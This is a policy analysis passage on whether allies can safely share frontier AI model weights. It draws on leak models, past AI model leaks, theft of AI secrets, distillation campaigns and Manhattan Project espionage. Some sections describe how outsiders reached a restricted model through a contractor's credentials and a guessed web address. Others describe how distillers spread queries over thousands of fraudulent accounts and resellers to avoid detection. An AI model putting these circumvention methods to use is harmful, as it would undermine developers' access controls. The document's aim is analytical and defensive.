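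The physicist David Robert Grimes, in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), modeled how fast a secret gets out as more people know it, to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon collapse. He assumed that each of N people has a small probability p of revealing the secret in a year, by accident or on purpose. The yearly leak rate is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the secret gets out within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ).

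Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that insiders exposed:

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet surveillance by the NSA | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Faulty forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes calculated, using the lowest rate, that at most 2,531 people could know a secret if the chance of exposure within five years was to stay below 5%. For ten years, the limit was 1,257.

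These limits are much less certain than they look. If 1,000 people know a secret for five years, the lowest rate gives a 2% chance of exposure and the highest gives 66%. A coalition could not base a staffing limit on a range that wide. The model is more useful for comparisons. As long as the risk is small, doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk, whichever rate is right.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called Grimes's head counts guesswork, because he included the NSA's entire workforce when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about the programme. Counting too many people makes each one look more trustworthy than they are. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes people look less trustworthy than they are.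 Grimes had acknowledged both problems, but nobody knows how far they cancel out.

Grimes's formula also fails when the number of people changes, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. In some of Grimes's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. The results for groups of constant size were unaffected. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, gives a general version of the formula that adds up the risk over time. A coalition that keeps admitting partners would need that version.

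Hagen also argued that one leak often fails to expose a conspiracy. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees revealed parts of the NSA's surveillance before Edward Snowden, but Snowden brought proof. This argument applies much less to model weights, because a thief can run the file to check that it works. A half-remembered training method is closer to Hagen's cases, since the buyer may need a lot of computing power to test it.

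Thieves may also have different motives from the people who exposed Grimes's three scandals, who objected to what their institutions were doing. An engineer guarding a commercial model may have no such objection, but a foreign state can offer the engineer money. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", that a secret is fragile when people lose little and gain a lot by betraying it. Spies also have good reason to keep quiet afterwards, so counting exposed secrets can miss many thefts. Ana Montes, for example, worked for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade before she was caught.

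Hagen still accepts that more people mean more risk, all else being equal. The risk depends largely on how an organisation divides its knowledge, since most of the staff at a large agency may know nothing worth stealing. A coalition admitting a partner should therefore ask how many more people will be able to copy the weights or learn the important methods.

### The case for pooling

Merging projects, unlike handing out copies of a model, could reduce the number of targets for thieves. If five countries each train a frontier model, thieves have five targets, and a merger could leave them with one. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do essentially all economically useful work. Fewer projects mean less "surface area", so the remaining ones might be easier to protect.

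The members could also combine their counterintelligence. One country's service may already suspect a job applicant another country is about to hire. At a joint site, the members could pay for guards, isolated networks and specially built hardware that would be too expensive to provide at five separate sites. The joint site might also need fewer staff with access to the weights than five laboratories doing much the same work.

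In the illustrative figures below, each national project has a 5% yearly risk.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| Five separate projects | 22.6% |
| One joint site, no better protected than a national project | 5% |
| One joint site with five times the security budget, if risk falls in proportion to spending | 1% |
| One joint site that attracts far more attacks, tripling its risk | 15% |
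| One joint site, with all five national projects still running | 26.5% |

The joint site is safer as long as its risk of theft stays below 22.6%. That leaves a lot of room for the added risk from being a more tempting target or having trouble managing staff from five countries. But the advantage disappears if the members keep their national projects or if each takes a copy of the joint model home.

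Pooling also changes who has an incentive to pay. At a single site, the members' efforts can add up, and in Varian's model such a system becomes more reliable as members with differing costs join. Free-riding, which weakest-link systems largely avoid, then returns because the member that gains the most for its money pays for everyone. In an American-led coalition, that would probably be the United States. American taxpayers might resent paying for the other members, but this arrangement would not make the weights less safe.

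Adding guards does not always improve security. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, an article about nuclear sites, Sagan described three ways extra forces can backfire: one fault can defeat several safeguards at once, guards may relax because they expect others to do the work, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of the three, including common faults. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding some could still help substantially. For a joint AI site, it is probably most practical to put one service in charge and have the others contribute information.

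A larger worry is that the joint model would be more valuable to steal, because merging budgets and researchers should produce a stronger model than any member could train alone. The project might also reach dangerous abilities sooner, which would leave less time to build its defences. The figures in the table count every theft as equally bad, so they somewhat understate the risk at the joint site.

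Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) notes that an international project could be harder to secure than a purely American government project because it has more participants. It also notes that the project would have more government help with security than private companies do, and that a monopoly on development would make the weights easier to protect. The proposal therefore requires members to stop frontier training outside the project. It also offers cheap access and a share of the profits to outside countries that do the same, partly to give them less reason to steal. An earlier Forethought essay tentatively opposed a single Western project anyway, because it would concentrate too much power.

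Pooling removes existing targets when members already have frontier models, as in a merger of several American companies. Most allies have none, so admitting them can only prevent future targets. Suppose that giving an ally a copy of the weights would add a 5% yearly risk of theft. If the ally would otherwise have a 30% chance of building a comparable model, also with a 5% risk, leaving it out would add only 1.5%. If it had a 50% chance of building one and would protect it badly, with a 15% risk, leaving it out would add 7.5%, and sharing the copy would be safer.

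## What do leaks from AI companies and their partners show?

Nobody can yet calculate how often a partner loses a frontier model, but several AI companies have lost models or secrets since 2023. Some losses came through the developer's own staff or computers. Others came through people the developer had trusted with access, and those cases are the closest thing to evidence about how an allied government might lose a model.

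### Recipients who leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded. Within days a programmer had written software that ran the smaller models on an ordinary laptop.

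Meta's approval process kept the first Llama model private for only about a week. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The most likely source is an approved applicant, or someone who gained approval under false pretences, since there is no sign of a break-in at Meta. The leak did Meta little lasting harm, and in July 2023 the company let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that it answered much like Mistral's best model, which customers could use only over a network. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The leaked model was an older one that Mistral had built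 from Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly.

The leaked file contained a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner identify whose copy leaked but not retrieve it. Mensch suggested only that the poster credit the company, and Mistral did not demand that the site delete the file.

As far as anyone knows, neither leak involved hacking. In each case, someone who already had a copy of the weights shared it, so better security at Meta's or Mistral's own data centres would not have helped.

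### Secrets lost by the developer itself

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging system of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The hacker copied details about the design of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024.

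Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began stealing confidential files in May 2022 and over the next year uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Ding pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Meanwhile, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the United States while he was in China.

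In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15 years in prison, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. By then, the oldest of the files had been out of Google's control for more than three years.

Neither loss involved a partner, so a developer that shared nothing would still have been exposed to both. Both were losses of know-how, not weights. If every member of a coalition did research, each member country would have a messaging system to protect and engineers to watch.

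### Mythos Preview

In testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and combined four of them to break out of a web browser's protections. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and only the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing were supposed to have access. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders had been using the model since the day it was announced.

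The outsiders belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that gathered information about unreleased AI models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group got in with that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of addresses Anthropic had used for earlier models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) traces their knowledge of Anthropic's habits to data that hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI. The group therefore benefited from security failures at two outside companies.

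The unauthorized users were able to use Mythos, but there is no report that they obtained its weights. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used it for harmless tasks, not cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the intruders from journalists. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared. VKTR noted that the company had not confirmed how they got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether anyone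 had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not seem to have published a fuller account since.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software security company Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model. He expected the danger to grow with each new partner. His warning about Glasswing is reasonable, but reports describe the contractor as a supplier to Anthropic, not a member of the programme. Anthropic would have needed people to evaluate the model even without sharing it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, since amateurs had. A state service would have tried harder than the Discord group, but Lindner gave no direct evidence that one had succeeded.

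Limiting access to a few partners did keep out some people who could have used the model for defence. According to the title of Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026), the intruders got the model before the US government's own cybersecurity agency did.

Because the weights stayed with Anthropic, it could end the intrusion by closing an account, which Meta and Mistral could not do. But two weeks is long enough to do damage with a model like this one. If the group had used it to find flaws in other people's software, they would still have known about those flaws after losing access.

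### Copying a model through its answers

The Discord group only wanted to try a model, which takes far less use than distilling one. In March 2023, Stanford researchers showed that distillation can be cheap by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The total cost was less than $600, and the resulting model followed instructions much as OpenAI's did.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT copied its style well enough to impress human raters but gained little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. A company that wants a stronger model's abilities must therefore query that model many times about each one.

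Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distillation attacks on its Claude models. Quartz (2026) reported that in a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date".

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Anthropic's accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
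| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | See above | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | See above | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | June 2026 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a report carried by Euronext. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. Anthropic says it recognises such campaigns from patterns across accounts, for example tens of thousands of near-identical requests that all exercise one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produced ready-made training data.

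Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The developers got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. The reseller replaced each account that Anthropic banned. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

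The fraudsters most often set up accounts through Anthropic's programmes for education, security research and startups. A coalition would probably want to offer easy access to the same kinds of users in allied countries, and it would have to expect the same abuse.

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in portraying its competitors as imitators and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls on chips. But OpenAI made similar accusations in early 2026, according to Axios, and the joint advisory that three US agencies issued in September listed the American models that each of six Chinese companies had targeted. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies counted 18 models for Moonshot alone.

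The advisory said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying Beijing ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

It is harder to establish how much the copying achieved. The agencies called distillation "the core" of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training a model left out the cost of the data it had obtained through distillation. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that he had offered no evidence and pointed to Kimi K3's own technical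 innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

The timing partly supports the doubters. Because of the June shutdown, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about three and a half weeks when Kratsios spoke. That is enough time to collect millions of answers, but little time to also train a large model on them and release it. Whatever Moonshot took, Kimi K3 did far worse than the leading closed models in that month's British and American cyber tests.

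Companies are mostly left to stop distillation themselves. In June Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in Fortune that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The September advisory suggested that companies secretly give slightly worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The Next Web objects that innocent customers would have no way to know they were getting worse answers. In a coalition, an allied ministry could be one of those customers, and it might find this harder to forgive than a blocked account.

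### Has anyone stolen closed weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of closed weights, and none seems to have come to light in the year since. This is true only if "theft" excludes leaks by people who already had a copy, because the Mistral model was private and someone with no right to publish its weights leaked them.

The lack of a public case is also weak evidence that no state has stolen closed weights. Someone who starts with a 20% estimate that it has happened, and who thinks such a theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public, should lower that estimate only to about 18%. If the chance of becoming public were 50%, the estimate would fall to about 11%.

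The chance that a theft becomes public is probably low. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. An owner who does notice may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its messages. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers posted the files for anyone to download, and the Mythos intrusion became known because the intruders gave a journalist a demonstration, but a spy would not publicize a theft in these ways.

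Theft is plausible given current defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, and that some developers have made no public security commitments.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Claude's weights had not been stolen. A company that had the weights could run the model itself, so it would have little reason to send 28.8 million requests through fake accounts. Alibaba and the others therefore probably did not have them. But an intelligence service could have stolen the weights and kept them from its own country's companies, perhaps to use them in hacking or to keep its access secret.

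### From companies to governments

None of these cases involved a government losing weights that a developer had given it. The people who leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model were probably researchers or employees without security clearances, who risked a lawsuit or their job. An official who leaks classified files risks prison, which should make governments safer recipients. But a government's copy would attract state intelligence services, which are far more capable than anyone known to have leaked a model so far. Nobody knows whether the threat of prison would lower the risk of losing the weights by more than these services would raise it.

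These cases also don't show how often shared models leak, because nobody has counted the recipients who kept their copies safe. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run other developers' closed models in their own data centres, and none of them has publicly reported losing the weights. This suggests that a partner with strong security can keep a copy safe for years, although a theft could have gone undetected or unreported.

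The clearest lesson for governments is that a government's promise to protect a model has to bind the companies it hires and let the model's owner cut off a single employee's login. Mistral chose its customer and Anthropic chose its contractor, but neither chose the individual who let the model out. Governments depend on contractors too, and Edward Snowden was working for one when he copied the NSA's files.

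Partners can also help catch thieves. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms helped Anthropic attribute some of the distillation campaigns, and the September advisory called for sharing such information with allied nations. A distiller who spreads requests across providers in several countries may look like an ordinary customer to each one, so the providers are more likely to notice the distillation if they compare what they see.

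## What did sharing atomic secrets among allies gain and cost?

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb, and Soviet spies stole much of it. The United States cut off most of the sharing in 1946 and resumed it fully only in 1958. The partnership therefore offers evidence about both sharing a dangerous technology with a close ally and withholding it.

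### What Britain contributed

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. A committee of British scientists, code-named MAUD, worked out the steps to build a bomb and reported in July 1941. American research was less urgent at the time. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, President Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm.

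Within a year the British had fallen behind. The US Army took over the American work, now called the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves, while Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Groves's security rules sharply reduced the exchange of information. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) recounts that British officials considered building a bomb alone but concluded that they could not finish it in time to affect the war in Europe. That left Britain little choice but to negotiate.

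Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* in August 1943. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war.

The agreement set different rules for different kinds of information. Members of a joint policy committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate advisers could exchange everything. Scientists in the two countries who were working on the same part of the research could exchange ideas freely. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and operation of large factories, where the United States was spending most of its money. Between allies, this was an early form of need-to-know, the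 rule that people get only the secrets their task requires.

About 35 British scientists joined a team at Berkeley, and 19 went to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. The 19 worked in most of the laboratory's groups, but not in those that prepared plutonium. Frisch led the group that first demonstrated the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount needed for a chain reaction. James Tuck suggested explosive lenses, which shape a blast to squeeze the bomb's core evenly from all sides. Egon Bretscher headed the Super Experiments group, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The "Super" was the planned hydrogen bomb.

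Groves praised these contributions but said the United States could have managed without them. Fakley, an official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, accepted that nobody can measure their value objectively. Britain clearly gained a great deal. In 1943 it spent about half a million pounds on its own project, while the American project's estimated cost had passed a billion dollars.

### How Fuchs got in

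Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Peierls recruited him to the British bomb project in 1941, and later that year Fuchs offered its secrets to Soviet intelligence. He went to the United States with the British mission in 1943 and joined the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos in 1944.

Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, describes how MI5, Britain's security service, cleared Fuchs despite warnings. In 1934 the German consul in Bristol told the police that Fuchs had been a Communist, but the information came from the Gestapo and British officials did not take it seriously. Whenever someone raised doubts about Fuchs later, MI5 mainly checked whether he was politically active in Britain, which a careful spy would avoid. One officer, d'Arcy Hughes, said that Fuchs was unlikely to cause trouble but might well be passing on information,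 and his colleagues cleared Fuchs anyway.

The Americans did not investigate Fuchs themselves. Groves accepted the British mission's assurance that British security had cleared all its members. In 1944 an MI5 officer advised against telling the Americans about Fuchs's background, writing that "it would not appear desirable to mention his proclivities". Groves therefore relied on a British judgement without knowing about the doubts behind it. As late as February 1950, the US Atomic Energy Commission still accepted British and Canadian clearances in the same way.

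The two countries also had trouble investigating the leak together. American codebreakers had deciphered Soviet messages that pointed to a spy in the British mission, and Fuchs confessed to MI5 in January 1950. But British officials, citing legal rules, kept the FBI from questioning him until late May. He then identified his American courier, Harry Gold, from photographs.

### Spies who were already inside

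Keeping the British out of Los Alamos would not have kept the bomb's design from Moscow. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist there, volunteered to spy in 1944. David Greenglass, an American army machinist at the laboratory, passed information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Hall, Greenglass and Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British mission, did not know of one another's spying, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history by the US Department of Energy. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that historians had identified another American spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, some 70 years later.

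| Spy | Route into the work | What he passed on | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British mission, Los Alamos | Detailed information on weapon design | Confessed in 1950; sentenced to 14 years |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist, Los Alamos | Bomb design and methods of separating uranium | Denied it when questioned; never charged |
| David Greenglass | American soldier, Los Alamos | Information on the plutonium bomb and part of its trigger | Confessed in 1950; sentenced to 15 years |
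| Alan Nunn May | British scientist sent to Canada | Reactor data and a tiny sample of uranium-235 | Confessed in 1946; sentenced to ten years |

One of the 19 members of the British mission at Los Alamos was a spy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that fewer than 0.1% of all Manhattan Project employees were spies. But one case is too few to show how risky the British were in general, and most of the project's employees knew too little to be useful to Moscow.

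Fuchs gave more detail than Hall, so excluding the British would have deprived the Soviet Union of its best source and of a way to check Hall's information. Soviet scientists worried that the FBI might be feeding them a false design, and the project's leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. Having two separate sources for the same design gave them confidence in it. A second leak of the same secret can therefore help a thief a lot when the first is hard to test.

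Most of these spies acted out of political belief. Britain and the United States had left the Soviet Union out of the project even though it was fighting on their side. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Dick White, a later head of the service, who thought Fuchs was angry that they were withholding vital information from an ally. This shows that excluding a country can give some insiders a reason to help it, though not that Roosevelt should have trusted Stalin.

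### Compartments and open meetings

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments so that most people knew only what their own job required. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, wanted more openness among the scientists there. Despite Groves's security concerns, he held weekly meetings where they discussed problems from across the laboratory.

The meetings let people with different skills work on the same problem. Nobody can say how many months this saved, because there was no second laboratory under stricter rules to compare with. The harm from compartments is easier to illustrate. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, handled uranium dangerously because the Army had not told them enough about the physics. Scientists from Los Alamos had to explain how to avoid an accidental chain reaction.

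Open discussion also gave spies a wider view of the work. But Fuchs needed to understand the plutonium bomb to do his job, so he would have learned much of what he stole even under strict compartments. Greenglass, who made parts in a workshop, knew less. Compartments probably limited what each spy could reveal, but Soviet intelligence partly got around this by recruiting in several places. Russell McNutt supplied designs for the Oak Ridge plant, and a physicist known to historians only by the code name MAR moved to Hanford, where the project made plutonium. In all, Moscow received about 10,000 pages of technical material.

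Groves's rules kept the project secret from Germany and Japan, and investigators removed several suspected Soviet sources at Berkeley and Chicago. But *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that security officers at Los Alamos read mail and listened to telephone calls and caught no spies. Groves later told Congress that the system was meant mainly to prevent leaks and careless talk, not to find disloyal people. The FBI and army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, shared responsibility for detecting espionage.

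The US government also deliberately released useful information when it published the Smyth Report, a long account of how the project had worked, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. The report left out many technical details, but Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium and as a checklist of problems to solve. Spies then supplied some of the missing details.

### How much time did the spies save Moscow?

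The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It was almost identical to the plutonium device that the United States had tested four years earlier.

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union fall between six months and three years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs alone had saved it between one and two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years in History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. The Energy Department's history estimates that all the spies together saved at least 12 to 18 months. The historian David Holloway thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two or three years.

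In an interview recounted in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov estimated that spying saved the Soviet bomb project "maybe one or two years at most". Flerov had an interest in crediting scientists. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information had made the bomb possible, and the scientists published records to prove otherwise. The scientists accepted that the spies had helped them avoid false trails, but said they still had many questions to solve.

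The historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked and adapted the stolen data so laboriously that they may have lost as much time as they gained. He accepts that they gained certainty. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to measure because the Soviet scientists repeated the work independently. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counters that checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. That seems generally right, and it suggests that espionage saved at least some months, but it doesn't show whether the saving was one year or three.

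Spying may have mattered even if it saved the Soviet bomb program only a little time. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he believed the Soviet bomb would deter the United States from intervening. By then the communists had also won in China and American troops had left South Korea, so the spying was at most one of several causes of the war.

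### What the McMahon Act cost

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). According to Brown, Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about the promise. In November 1945 President Truman signed another statement, which called for "full and effective cooperation" with Britain and Canada. When Britain asked for help building plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson explained to State Department colleagues that American officials also worried about putting such reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

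Congress ended most of the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act. Senator McMahon's original bill had allowed some exchange of scientific information. While Congress was considering it, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada that included Nunn May. Congress renamed the section on "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and made passing on restricted nuclear data punishable by death. A leak through an allied laboratory thus helped to end the alliance's sharing. Fuchs's spying played no part in the decision because it had not yet been discovered.

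The Act probably prevented some further losses. Fuchs had returned to Britain weeks earlier to head theoretical physics at Harwell, its atomic research centre, and he kept spying intermittently. If the United States had gone on sharing its weapons research, he might have seen much of it before his arrest. Donald Maclean, another Soviet agent, handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington until 1948. But the Act could not undo the sharing that had already taken place, and British scientists kept the knowledge they had gained at Los Alamos.

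In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that "we could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain had been unable to build a bomb alone during the war, but it now had scientists trained in the American project. It tested its first bomb in October 1952. According to Fakley, when the two countries compared their weapons in 1958, they found they had developed remarkably similar technology. Britain had paid to solve many problems that the United States had already solved.

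Excluding Britain also caused trouble for the American programme. Under a 1946 arrangement, the two countries split new uranium ore equally. British stocks grew beyond what Britain needed, while the United States ran short. In January 1948 they made a new deal with Canada that gave the Americans most of the ore. It also replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending the requirement for British consent before the United States used the bomb. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas. Arneson acknowledged that the United States shared less in practice than Britain wanted.

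### Why sharing resumed in 1958

The Soviet test of 1949 gave Britain a new argument for pooling efforts, but Fuchs's arrest in February 1950 stopped the talks. Brown thinks the arrest ended what little chance there was of a joint programme. However, British government historians say in *What's the Context?* (2020) that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation, partly because everyone knew there were American spies too. Both accounts are plausible, since the McMahon Act had left little cooperation to lose.

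Britain tried to repair the damage by introducing positive vetting, in which investigators examine a person's background instead of relying on existing files. Kassimeris and Price (2023), in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, say the government wanted to show the Americans that it took security seriously. The tighter rules kept some scientists from continuing secret work. MI5 also watched Fuchs's closest colleagues for years. It had tapped Peierls's telephone and intercepted his mail, although an earlier investigation had found nothing of security interest except his Russian wife and a visit to the Soviet Union.

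By the mid-1950s Britain also had bombers and a small stock of atomic weapons, and in November 1957 it successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. The United States now had less to lose by sharing designs, because Britain could already make much of what it was asking about. But vetting and technical ability did not restore full cooperation quickly. The 1958 agreement came six years after Britain's first atomic test, and in 1956 the two governments fell out over the British and French attack on Egypt during the Suez crisis.

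The immediate push to resume cooperation came in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan then proposed pooling efforts, and President Eisenhower agreed. In 1958, Congress amended the law to let the United States exchange weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain and the United States then signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons.

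The "substantial progress" condition limited the risk of helping new countries build a bomb. It also meant that an ally had to build its own weapons, and protect its own secrets from spies, before it could receive American secrets. A similar American rule for frontier AI would encourage allies to train additional models that sharing might have made unnecessary.

### Bomb designs compared with model weights

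A bomb design was useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, and making those took most of the effort. The Soviet Union had to find ore, build reactors and assign thousands of forced labourers and many of its best scientists to the project. Model weights are closer to a finished weapon, because a thief needs only chips to run them. But stolen weights lose much of their value within about a year, while the information Fuchs passed to the Soviets in 1945 was still valuable in 1949.

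Algorithmic secrets, which are useless without chips and data, are more like bomb designs. Stolen designs can also weaken controls on materials. After the war the Western allies tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, leaving the Soviet Union with poorer ore. The Soviets would have struggled to make a uranium bomb with it, but it was good enough for producing plutonium, and their spies had supplied a design for a plutonium bomb. A stolen training method that needs less computing power could similarly weaken controls on chips.

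Chips may still be easier to control than nuclear materials were. Belfield notes that each type of equipment covered by the main nuclear export-control group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. But chip controls would do little to stop an intelligence service that already has chips from running a stolen model.

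## How do intelligence alliances and joint weapons programmes limit who knows what?

Britain and the United States agreed to share intercepted foreign communications in March 1946, five months before Congress ended most atomic sharing between them. The intelligence partnership still exists, and NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release* traces it to wartime codebreaking that also involved Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The five countries are now known as the Five Eyes. By default they exchange all the signals intelligence they gather, along with their methods, according to Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018).

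The current agreement is secret, but governments have released older versions and many of the American rules. The alliance had common rules from the start. Each government based its own regulations on NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), though agencies could adapt the wording.

Under Executive Order 13526, American officials may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible (a clearance), they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information. Some secrets also belong to compartments, which require separate permission even for people with a high enough clearance. The order directs agencies to keep their most restricted programmes few and the number of people in each reasonably small.

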